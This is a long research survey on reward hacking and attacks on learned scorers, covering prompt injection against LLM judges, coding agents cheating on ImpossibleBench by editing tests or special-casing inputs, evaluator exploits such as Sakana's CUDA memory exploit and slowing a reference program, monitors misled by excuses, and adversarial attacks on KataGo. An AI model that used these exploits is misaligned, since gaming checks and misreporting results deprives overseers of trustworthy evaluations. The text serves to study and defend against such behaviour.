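The results for search rerankers apply most directly to an LLM judge that compares several answers in one prompt, where an instruction inside one answer can affect how the judge evaluates the others. A reward model scores each answer separately, so an instruction to pick the passage with the marker doesn't apply. Relevance cues are a more likely threat to a reward model, but the success rates for rerankers don't apply to it because rerankers are trained to detect relevance rather than to predict which answer people would prefer.

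Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reward models. They tested strings found using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. Among answers that a benchmark lists as the worse of a pair, the strings raised the share scoring at least 4 from 38% to 81%. They tested only this reward model, which is from the same family as the model used to find the strings.

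In best-of-N sampling, planted text changes which candidate is chosen only if some candidates contain it and others don't. If a web page causes the policy to recommend a bad product in 5% of its drafts, and the page's wording gives those drafts the highest scores, best-of-16 will return the recommendation 56% of the time.

The near-empty answers are less of a worry during use. The judges that approved them had a reference answer, which a live selector lacks, and a policy rarely submits a lone colon. An agent that crashes might return a blank answer, but a simple length check would catch it.

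### What the defences achieve

Qian and colleagues recommend a privileged channel for trusted instructions, so that the model can tell them from data, but they didn't build one. Li and colleagues' results suggest how much such separation could help. Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the markup that divides a conversation into turns. Discarding every string with such markup, or with words that suggest a verdict, cut Omni-Judge's error rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text such as "Okay," also fooled it. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not remove ordinary false claims from the data.

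A warning in the judge's prompt is a weaker form of separation. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content, and the share of altered passages that received a 3 fell from about 42% to 10%. Its grades also differed more from those of human assessors, with the average error rising from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one dataset.

Filters work well on attacks like those in their training data. In the shopping study, an off-the-shelf detector caught the fixed instruction but missed nearly all the model-written reviews and reasoning. After Yin and colleagues fine-tuned it on attacks for 104 queries, it detected all seven kinds, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97%. But when one document in ten was an attack, 29% of its alarms were false. These figures imply that it flags about 3% to 4% of clean documents, so if one document in a thousand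 were an attack, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Tamber and Lin's classifier, trained to spot inserted hateful sentences, missed 12% to 26% of other inserted sentences and flagged 13% of clean passages from a finance forum. Neither team tested attacks rewritten to avoid the filter.

Comparing candidates in several formats could help when an attack works in only one of them. An attack that redefined relevance fooled Qwen3-8B in 84% of choices among four passages but only 8% of choices between two, so a system that required both formats to agree would stop most of those attacks. That requirement would barely protect GPT-4.1-mini, which the attack fooled at least 99.8% of the time in every format. Yin and colleagues tested the formats only separately.

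Retraining on varied examples has had the best results so far. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on their strings, and its error rate on strings found with other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The same method failed on Omni-Judge, where the error rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%, because most of its training strings were of only two types. Giving nine types of string equal weight lowered the rate to 10.0%.

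A new search through each retrained judge's own likely continuations found no string that worked among 50 candidates for Omni-Judge and 807 for Qwen3-30B. But 3,954 new strings found on two other models still produced a 12.3% error rate on Omni-Judge. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a judge with strings found on other models, even when a search of the judge's own output finds none that work.

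## Models that exploit their own scorer during a task

A language model with fixed weights can optimise a score if it receives the result of each attempt and can try again. Its output depends on its context, the text it reads before answering. If the context contains earlier attempts, their scores and comments on them, the model can keep whatever seemed to raise the score and change the rest. A policy in best-of-N sampling doesn't get this feedback.

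Feedback can make exploits much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a model's first drafts are exploits. Six independent drafts then have about a 6% chance of including at least one exploit. If the model sees each rejection, and each rejection doubles the chance that the next draft is an exploit, the chance of at least one in six drafts rises to about 51%.

When a model exploits its own scorer during a task, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. The idea goes back to two 2024 papers. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, studied feedback loops in simulated environments. In one environment, a model kept rewriting tweets to get more engagement. As a side effect, the tweets became more toxic, which the score didn't measure. The other paper, by Jane Pan and colleagues, examined whether the score becomes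 inaccurate even for what it is supposed to measure.

### Essays revised for a model judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay using the scores and suggestions. The team ran five rounds on each of 23 essays by real applicants. Human graders then scored every version using the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one version from the same run of revisions.

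With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both scores kept rising. The GPT-4 judge also scored the essays too high, but the human scores improved too, so the gap was less serious.

The team also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, either one or three. The gap was clear when both roles saw the same number, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the team could easily have missed a real gap.

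Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge, being the same model, share blind spots and drift towards essays that both misjudge. One of their own results counts against this. When the same model scored each essay without the preceding dialogue, these "offline" scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays exploited a flaw in how the model scores essays, the offline scores should have been too high as well. The dialogue seems a likelier cause. A judge that has asked for more vivid details, and sees that the author added some, may give credit for following the advice.

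If so, an operator could easily catch the problem by having a fresh copy of the judge score the final version. But the author never received the offline judge's scores. An author that received them might eventually find essays that the offline judge overrates.

*Honesty to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, found similar behaviour in somewhat stronger models. GPT-4o and o1-preview sometimes gamed a task's specification after reflecting on their earlier attempts, without prior training on such tasks.

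### Tests that no correct program can pass

Coding agents often get feedback from automatic tests. These tests are ordinary code, not learned reward models, so results from them don't show how often a policy would fool a learned scorer. But researchers can set up tests precisely enough to tell when an agent has exploited them.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same input. A correct program fails in both versions, so the benchmark counted every pass as cheating. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a report of the failures after each submission. Their instructions were to leave the tests alone and, if a test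 was wrong, to stop and explain instead of writing code to get around it.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench Verified and on 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one task, where the tests expected a single value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 defined a type of object that compares as equal to any string. Other programs checked for the exact input used in a test, or counted how often a test had called them and returned a different answer on the second call.

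The next table gives cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, in percent, before and after various changes to the set-up.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | 33 | 38 |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54 | 66 |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 55 |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
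| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 49 | 12 |

Instructions mattered far more on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting problems with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated on more than 85% with a prompt that didn't tell them to pass the tests. That makes it harder to argue that the models were only obeying one of two contradictory orders in the loosest prompt, which told them to follow the description and also to pass all the tests.

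Models also tamper with the evaluation, or tailor their code to the tests, on realistic problems that have genuine solutions, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, from the makers of GSO, a benchmark for speeding up code. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise reports explicit reward hacking by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Gaming and honest mistakes

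In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created a situation where it is hard to tell whether a model is trying to cheat or just following a wrong test. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests and left the other tests correct. The models couldn't edit the tests. At each turn, a model saw one failing test and revised its program. A separate set of correct, hidden tests measured the program's real quality.

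All six models in the study got worse as they revised, and most dropped furthest at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over eight turns, but it kept improving when the feedback was correct. GPT-5 tended to alternate between changing its program to satisfy a wrong test and undoing the change when a correct test failed.

Chen and colleagues sorted the bad revisions into three main types:

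- hard coding, where the program returns a fixed answer for the test's input;
- logic overfitting, where a more general rule is bent to fit the wrong test;
- semantic drift, where the program now violates the problem statement or solves a different problem.

Semantic drift was the most common type for most models, at 40% to 70% of the errors. Chen and colleagues count all three types as in-context reward hacking, which seems too broad. A model that revises its reading of the problem after a test fails, and rewrites its program to match, is doing normal debugging. Hard coding is more suspicious because it changes the answer only for the tested input, while the rest of the program still follows the original reading.

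The ImpossibleBench results are better evidence of deliberate gaming, since the agents broke explicit instructions. Giving agents the option to ask for a human removed about five sixths of GPT-5's cheating, which suggests that GPT-5 could usually tell something was wrong with the tests, and that the set-up caused some of the cheating. Without that option, agents had instructions to stop, but the system kept reporting failures and required them to use all their turns. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

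A model's explanation doesn't settle whether it exploited a test deliberately. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated database settings, but a rigged test still expected the old value. The model kept the old behaviour and justified this as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented it or had misunderstood the task.

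The distinction affects which remedy will work. An instruction not to cheat can't help a model that mistakes a wrong test result for a correct one. Such a model needs more reliable feedback, or training to question it. Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong test results to the training of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the number of bad revisions fell from 855 to 85. After eight turns of partly wrong feedback, the model solved 50.5% of the problems, compared with 41.4% for a version trained without those examples. But it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

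### Program search and the AI CUDA Engineer

Program search runs the same kind of loop for longer and with more candidates. A language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system shows the model some of the best ones and asks it to improve them. The evaluators in this research are mostly ordinary code, as the coding tests were.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system of this kind for writing CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The evaluator checked that a kernel gave the same output as a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and measured how much faster it ran. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed a median speedup of 1.34 times, and up to 381 times on certain operations.

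Outsiders couldn't reproduce the speedups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer, and the company published a correction within days. Sakana wrote that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in "a number of cases" (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company also said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise the paper. Halfacree's original article mentions that Sakana had discarded some early results before the announcement because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

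In a September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark behind the original claims. They flagged 88 as flawed, and excluding those reduced the average speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x.

Lange and colleagues print two of the "cheating" kernels, and both are arguably correct. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the reference, because the reference does the calculation wastefully. The other, 124 times faster, skips a softmax, an operation that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. In that task every list has only one number, so the answer is always 1. Both kernels give the right output for a badly designed task. The memory exploit in the original system instead got around the check for right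 output, but the published speedups don't distinguish between these two kinds of case.

The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions. This helps guard against kernels that work only for one case, but some kernels that did well at the size used during the search still lost their advantage at other sizes.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that the search may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores. The guide recommends rejecting programs that contain certain risky commands and checking the winning programs on held-out data after the search. It also recommends fixed random seeds, so that every candidate is tested on the same inputs. This prevents a candidate from winning because it happened to get easier inputs, but it makes the inputs predictable,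 which helps a program that has memorised the answers. Using fresh, unpredictable inputs for the final check would address both risks.

### Keeping the scorer secret

Hiding an evaluator's source code doesn't prevent many exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without access to the evaluators' code. The models found exploits in 323 of the tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the expected three. Because the team asked for shortcuts, the 16% doesn't measure how often agents would exploit tasks unprompted.

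Reading an evaluator's code makes unusual exploits easier to find. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submitted kernel's. On an average pooling task, an agent that could read the evaluator realized it could raise this number by slowing down the reference program. It searched the computer's memory for the program and altered it to perform pointless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The evaluator reported a 93,862-fold speedup.

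Agents without the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts, while agents with the code used it twice. This is weak evidence that keeping the code secret helps. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 6%, and even at 1%, an attacker with 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the agents with the code worked in a repair process that closed each exploit after they found it, which gave them more reason to try something unusual.

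Agents that weren't given the evaluator's code could often exploit the evaluator by simpler methods. On a matrix multiplication task, they exploited KernelBench's original evaluator in 76% of attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% with Claude Opus 4.7. KernelBench's code is public, so the models may have learned about it in training. A private evaluator is easier to hide, but an agent that receives scores can still work out a good deal about it.

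In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how quickly a search can find an exploit using only the evaluator's verdicts. Ray wrote faulty evaluators for arithmetic answers and for JSON tool calls, the structured text a model uses to operate other software. The search drew answers from a fixed set of templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial.

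These figures mainly reflect how bad the evaluators were. In a separate test, the tool-call evaluator accepted 87% of wrong answers. Two wrong answers picked at random would include an accepted one 98% of the time, which matches the result without any clever searching. There were no exploits in 100 trials with stricter evaluators, but Ray had designed those evaluators to reject the kinds of mistakes in the templates.

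In a test of existing software, the open-source checker Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct number somewhere in the text, but not as a properly marked final answer. Whether accepting them is a fault depends on what the operator wants the checker to accept.

### Repeated attack and repair

Secrecy is more useful when the defender's own attackers are exempt from it. Zhong and colleagues built a loop on this principle, with a language model in each role:

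1. A "hacker" tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes. If it doesn't, the system undoes the change.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds on each task, and tasks with similar evaluators share repairs. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, which is weaker than the models that supplied the test attacks.

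The table gives the percentage of attacks that still worked on the matrix multiplication task after different versions of the loop. For the hinted attacks, the team told the attacking model about exploits that other researchers had published. The attacking models never saw the evaluator's code.

| How the hacker worked during repair | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hinted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hint | Claude Opus 4.7, hinted | Claude Opus 4.7, no hint |
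|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 62 | 76 | 44 | 61 |
| Without the code, repairs not shared | 52 | 20 | 44 | 61 |
| Without the code, repairs shared | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| With the code, repairs not shared | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the code, repairs shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the evaluator's code or shared repairs, the loop did nothing to stop Claude Opus 4.7 from exploiting the evaluator. Giving the hacker the code fixed this almost completely, so a developer who hides an evaluator from users should still show it to the people and models testing it.

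The zeros in the last row mean only that the final evaluator resisted a fixed set of attacks. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and replayed them against each repaired evaluator, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the team stopped the run after 14 rounds (including rounds that only shared repairs). The final evaluator therefore probably still had exploits that an attacker with the code could find.

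The raw evaluator at the end of the loop also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution that never used PyTorch's standard method for loading custom kernels. The fixer blocked this method along with the exploits, and the reference solution still passed. In round 11 the fixer tested a solution that used the method, saw it fail and narrowed the repair, but the broader version returned in the next rounds, copied from other tasks. The team later had a model relax the two repairs responsible, which brought the pass rate for honest solutions back to 92% or 98%, depending on the model that wrote them. Relaxing the repairs was safe only late in the process. On the evaluator from round 5, it raised the success rate of Gemini's hinted attacks from 5% to 41%.

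Results were weaker on 77 more varied tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, while that of exploits devised by people fell only from 50% to 39%. Honest solutions passed 65% of the time, down from 76%. Some tasks can't have a sound evaluator in their present form. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment this leaves the same traces as an ordinary deletion.

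### Limiting what the model can learn from the score

Hiding the tests is the most direct way to stop agents from using them as feedback. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked best for models like Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing programs that recognised a test's input.

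A hidden test stays independent only while its results don't influence the search. If an operator runs a program search, checks the winner on held-out data, and starts again whenever the winner fails, one may eventually pass by luck or through a fault in the held-out check. The same applies to a fresh judge for essays, or to a second reward model that checks an agent's final answer. Such a second scorer would fit naturally in OpenHands' retry loop, which gives the agent its score and likely faults.

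Limits on rounds or queries, like the five-draw limit on reasoning steps, help when exploits are rare but do little when they are common. Allowing only one submission in ImpossibleBench would have lowered the average cheating rate by five percentage points and the ordinary success rate by three. In Chen and colleagues' tests, most models did the greatest damage at the first revision, so even a limit of one revision would not have prevented it.

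Monitors can catch some of the remaining cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models transcripts of successful cheating, the models flagged 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where plausible excuses are easier to write. A monitor is also a learned scorer, and a model with access to its verdicts could learn to write better excuses.

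*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) monitors the policy's internal activations with linear probes, detectors that need little compute and that Anthropic uses in its newer safety classifiers. The method pushes the activations back only when they point strongly enough towards reward hacking. The researchers compared this with putting a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt. The list worked well, but they expect it to become less reliable in long tasks, as the system condenses earlier text and other agents add conflicting instructions.

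## Go programs: attacks on a learned evaluator that guides search

Programs that play the board game Go use a learned evaluator throughout their search, unlike most program-search systems. Researchers have repeatedly trained attackers against one Go program, KataGo, which is free and plays better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network that takes a position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo follows promising moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses it to update its assessment of those moves. Each repetition is called a "visit", and KataGo needs about 128 visits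 per move to play at a superhuman level.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning corresponds to the proxy reward, and the result of the game, which the rules determine exactly, corresponds to the true reward. An exploit is a losing position that KataGo evaluates as winning.

Attacking KataGo differs from attacking a live reward model in three important ways. KataGo's evaluator learned from the results of games that KataGo played against itself, not from human preferences, so its labels don't have the ambiguity of human judgements. The attacker and KataGo take turns, so the attacker can lead the game step by step towards a position that KataGo misjudges. One network both proposes moves and evaluates positions, so its proposals and evaluations can share the same errors.

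### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a much smaller network to beat KataGo. The smaller network played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

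The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the team switched to a stronger version or one with more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team added a rule against early passing, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the best move. Another attacker learned to set up such positions.

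Retraining the attacker against the version with the rule produced a different attack, which also worked against the version without it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a closed loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to the loop more than once, because information travels around the loop with no sign of where it started.

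The attacker played at beginner level in more than 2,300 online games and lost to a novice on the research team. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

### More search against the same attacker

The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

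| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but far too slowly to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

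A lower win rate for the attacker also doesn't prove that KataGo judged the loops better. The attacker predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. When an older version of the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won every game in a small test.

To separate these effects, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight. So search corrects some of the evaluator's mistakes.

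However, those games came from an attacker that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The finished attacker had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and KataGo had to spot its traps earlier. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the earlier attacker. If ten moves looked plausible at each turn, looking two moves further could mean checking 100 times as many sequences. The team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

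The likely explanation is that search corrects an evaluation only when it reaches positions that the evaluator judges correctly. Until the search gets close to the capture, it keeps reaching positions that the evaluator misjudges in the same way. An attacker that trains against more search learns to delay the capture.

Go suits extra search because later positions are often easier to judge and a finished game has an exact score. Best-of-N sampling only adds more candidates for the same reward model to score. In these tests, more search generally reduced KataGo's losses, but wider beam searches sometimes made language models less accurate. Extra search would probably help a language system in a similar way only if it led to something more reliable than the scorer, such as a proof checker.

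### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's.

The attack worked much better when a person adapted it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on a popular Go server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move and, according to the project's web page *Human games*, won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. Other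 players have used the attack against further programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

The attacker needed about a million training games to find the weakness, but Pelrine learned to exploit it without studying many games. Someone who finds an exploit on an open program can therefore use it against closed ones without seeing their weights or querying them many times.

### The first patch

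In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with loops. By May 2023, a patched network with search beat the original attacker in all 400 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched networks. It won 47% of games against the May network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits. It still captured loops, but in a different part of the board.

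This additional training took a lot of compute, and the team estimated very roughly that a 90% win rate might take 10,000 GPU-days, several times as much as the original attack. Such an increase would have been a real gain for the defence, but later attackers did well with much less compute.

### Three defences and new attackers

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

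- **Known positions.** This is KataGo's own patch, after a year or more of training.
- **Repeated rounds.** The team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were against itself.
- **A different architecture.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from nearby points. This might explain why it misjudges large loops. The team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

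The table shows each new attacker's win rate, with the defender's visits per move in brackets. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computation used to train the defender.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Loop | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
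| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Loop | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, by the ninth-round attacker | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, by a separate attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, by a second separate attacker | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

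In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer explains that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the loops.

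Three of the attackers (the gift attacker and the two separate ones) won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits against KataGo's 512, so the attackers weren't winning by searching more than KataGo. Even an amateur could avoid the losing moves almost every time.

The nine rounds gave partial protection. With 16 or more visits, the final KataGo usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and with 4,096 visits it nearly always beat the two separate attackers. But the ninth-round attacker shows that the defended network still had weaknesses even when it searched heavily. The separate attackers may have missed these weaknesses because of how their training began. The team found attack training hard to predict, with long periods of little progress and occasional sudden jumps, so one failed attacker is weak evidence that a defence works.

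Convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, because the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer with 512 visits before any new training. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got stronger at ordinary Go. The full attack on the transformer took a lot of computation relative to the defender's training, which took only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's new training took 409 GPU-days, and most of its computation had gone into the original attack on KataGo.

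*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes another architecture, ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It lowered the success rate of an attack program from 70.44% to 23.91%. To measure robustness to new attacks, researchers would have to train an attacker against ResTNet itself, as Tseng and colleagues did with their transformer.

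### Why patches worked only on known attacks

Patches worked very well against the attacks they targeted. After Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer loop attack to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the loop attacker's fell from 65% to 3% with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the newly patched network. It reached the 75% win rate in the table by using a larger, more oblong loop. A person who could defend against one of these loops could almost certainly defend against the other.

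In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that loops of stones vary in size, in how many empty points they touch, in the state of the group inside, and in many other ways. KataGo's self-play games cover a similar variety of ordinary fights but rarely contain loops. An attacker finds one or two variants that KataGo misjudges and specialises in them, so a patch based on the attacker's games does not address many of the others.

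Wu gives a similar account in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many unusual cases to cover with examples.

These results suggest caution about adversarial training of reward models. Bukharin and colleagues' attack on reward models stopped working after two rounds of training, but in Go, nine rounds were not enough. The comparison is loose because the systems and attacks are very different, but it is a good reason to test a defence against several new attackers with different starting points before concluding that it has worked.

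Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might still protect KataGo. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to find those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282.

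## How live exploits differ from training-time reward hacking

KataGo's weights stayed the same throughout each attack, so after losing a game it began the next one with the same weakness. In training-time reward hacking, the model's weights change so that it writes exploits more often.

Researchers at Meta observed reward hacking while training an agent on simulated smartphone tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. Fixed rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and an LLM judge checks free text. When the team used the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to cheat on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It filled the message with increasingly complex strings of code, which the judge wrongly accepted. In one task,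 the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It wrote "Here's what I found" and then put template code where the name belonged. The team added a check on the answer's style, which stopped the hacking in follow-up experiments.

A best-of-N system with the same judge could also have returned such a message if the policy had happened to write one. The style check would then have fixed the problem from the next query on. After training, the policy routinely writes these messages, so the developer has to repair the verifier and also either retrain the policy or go back to an earlier version.

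The table compares the two problems for a live system whose policy has fixed weights.

| | Live exploit | Training-time reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One output | The weights, and so later outputs |
| How long it lasts | Until the operator changes the scorer or the selection method | Until the developer retrains or replaces the policy |
| Who sets the strength of optimisation | The operator, through N or λ, and users who keep retrying | The developer, through the length of training and any KL penalty |
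| How far the search reaches | With best-of-N, at most N times the policy's own probability for an answer | No fixed limit |
| Useful records | Every candidate and score for a query | Sampled outputs, rewards and saved versions of the policy |
| Fastest repair | Switch off or replace the scorer | Return to an unaffected version |
| Who adapts | Users and outsiders, after release | The policy, during training |

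### The same reward models under selection and training

The best-known comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), optimised answers from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against the same reward models, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true reward instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those pairs and supplied the proxy reward.

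With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true reward over the original policy. α describes how quickly optimisation increases that gain at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own α and β. The formulas use the square root because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its root behaves like a distance.

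The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

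The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation.

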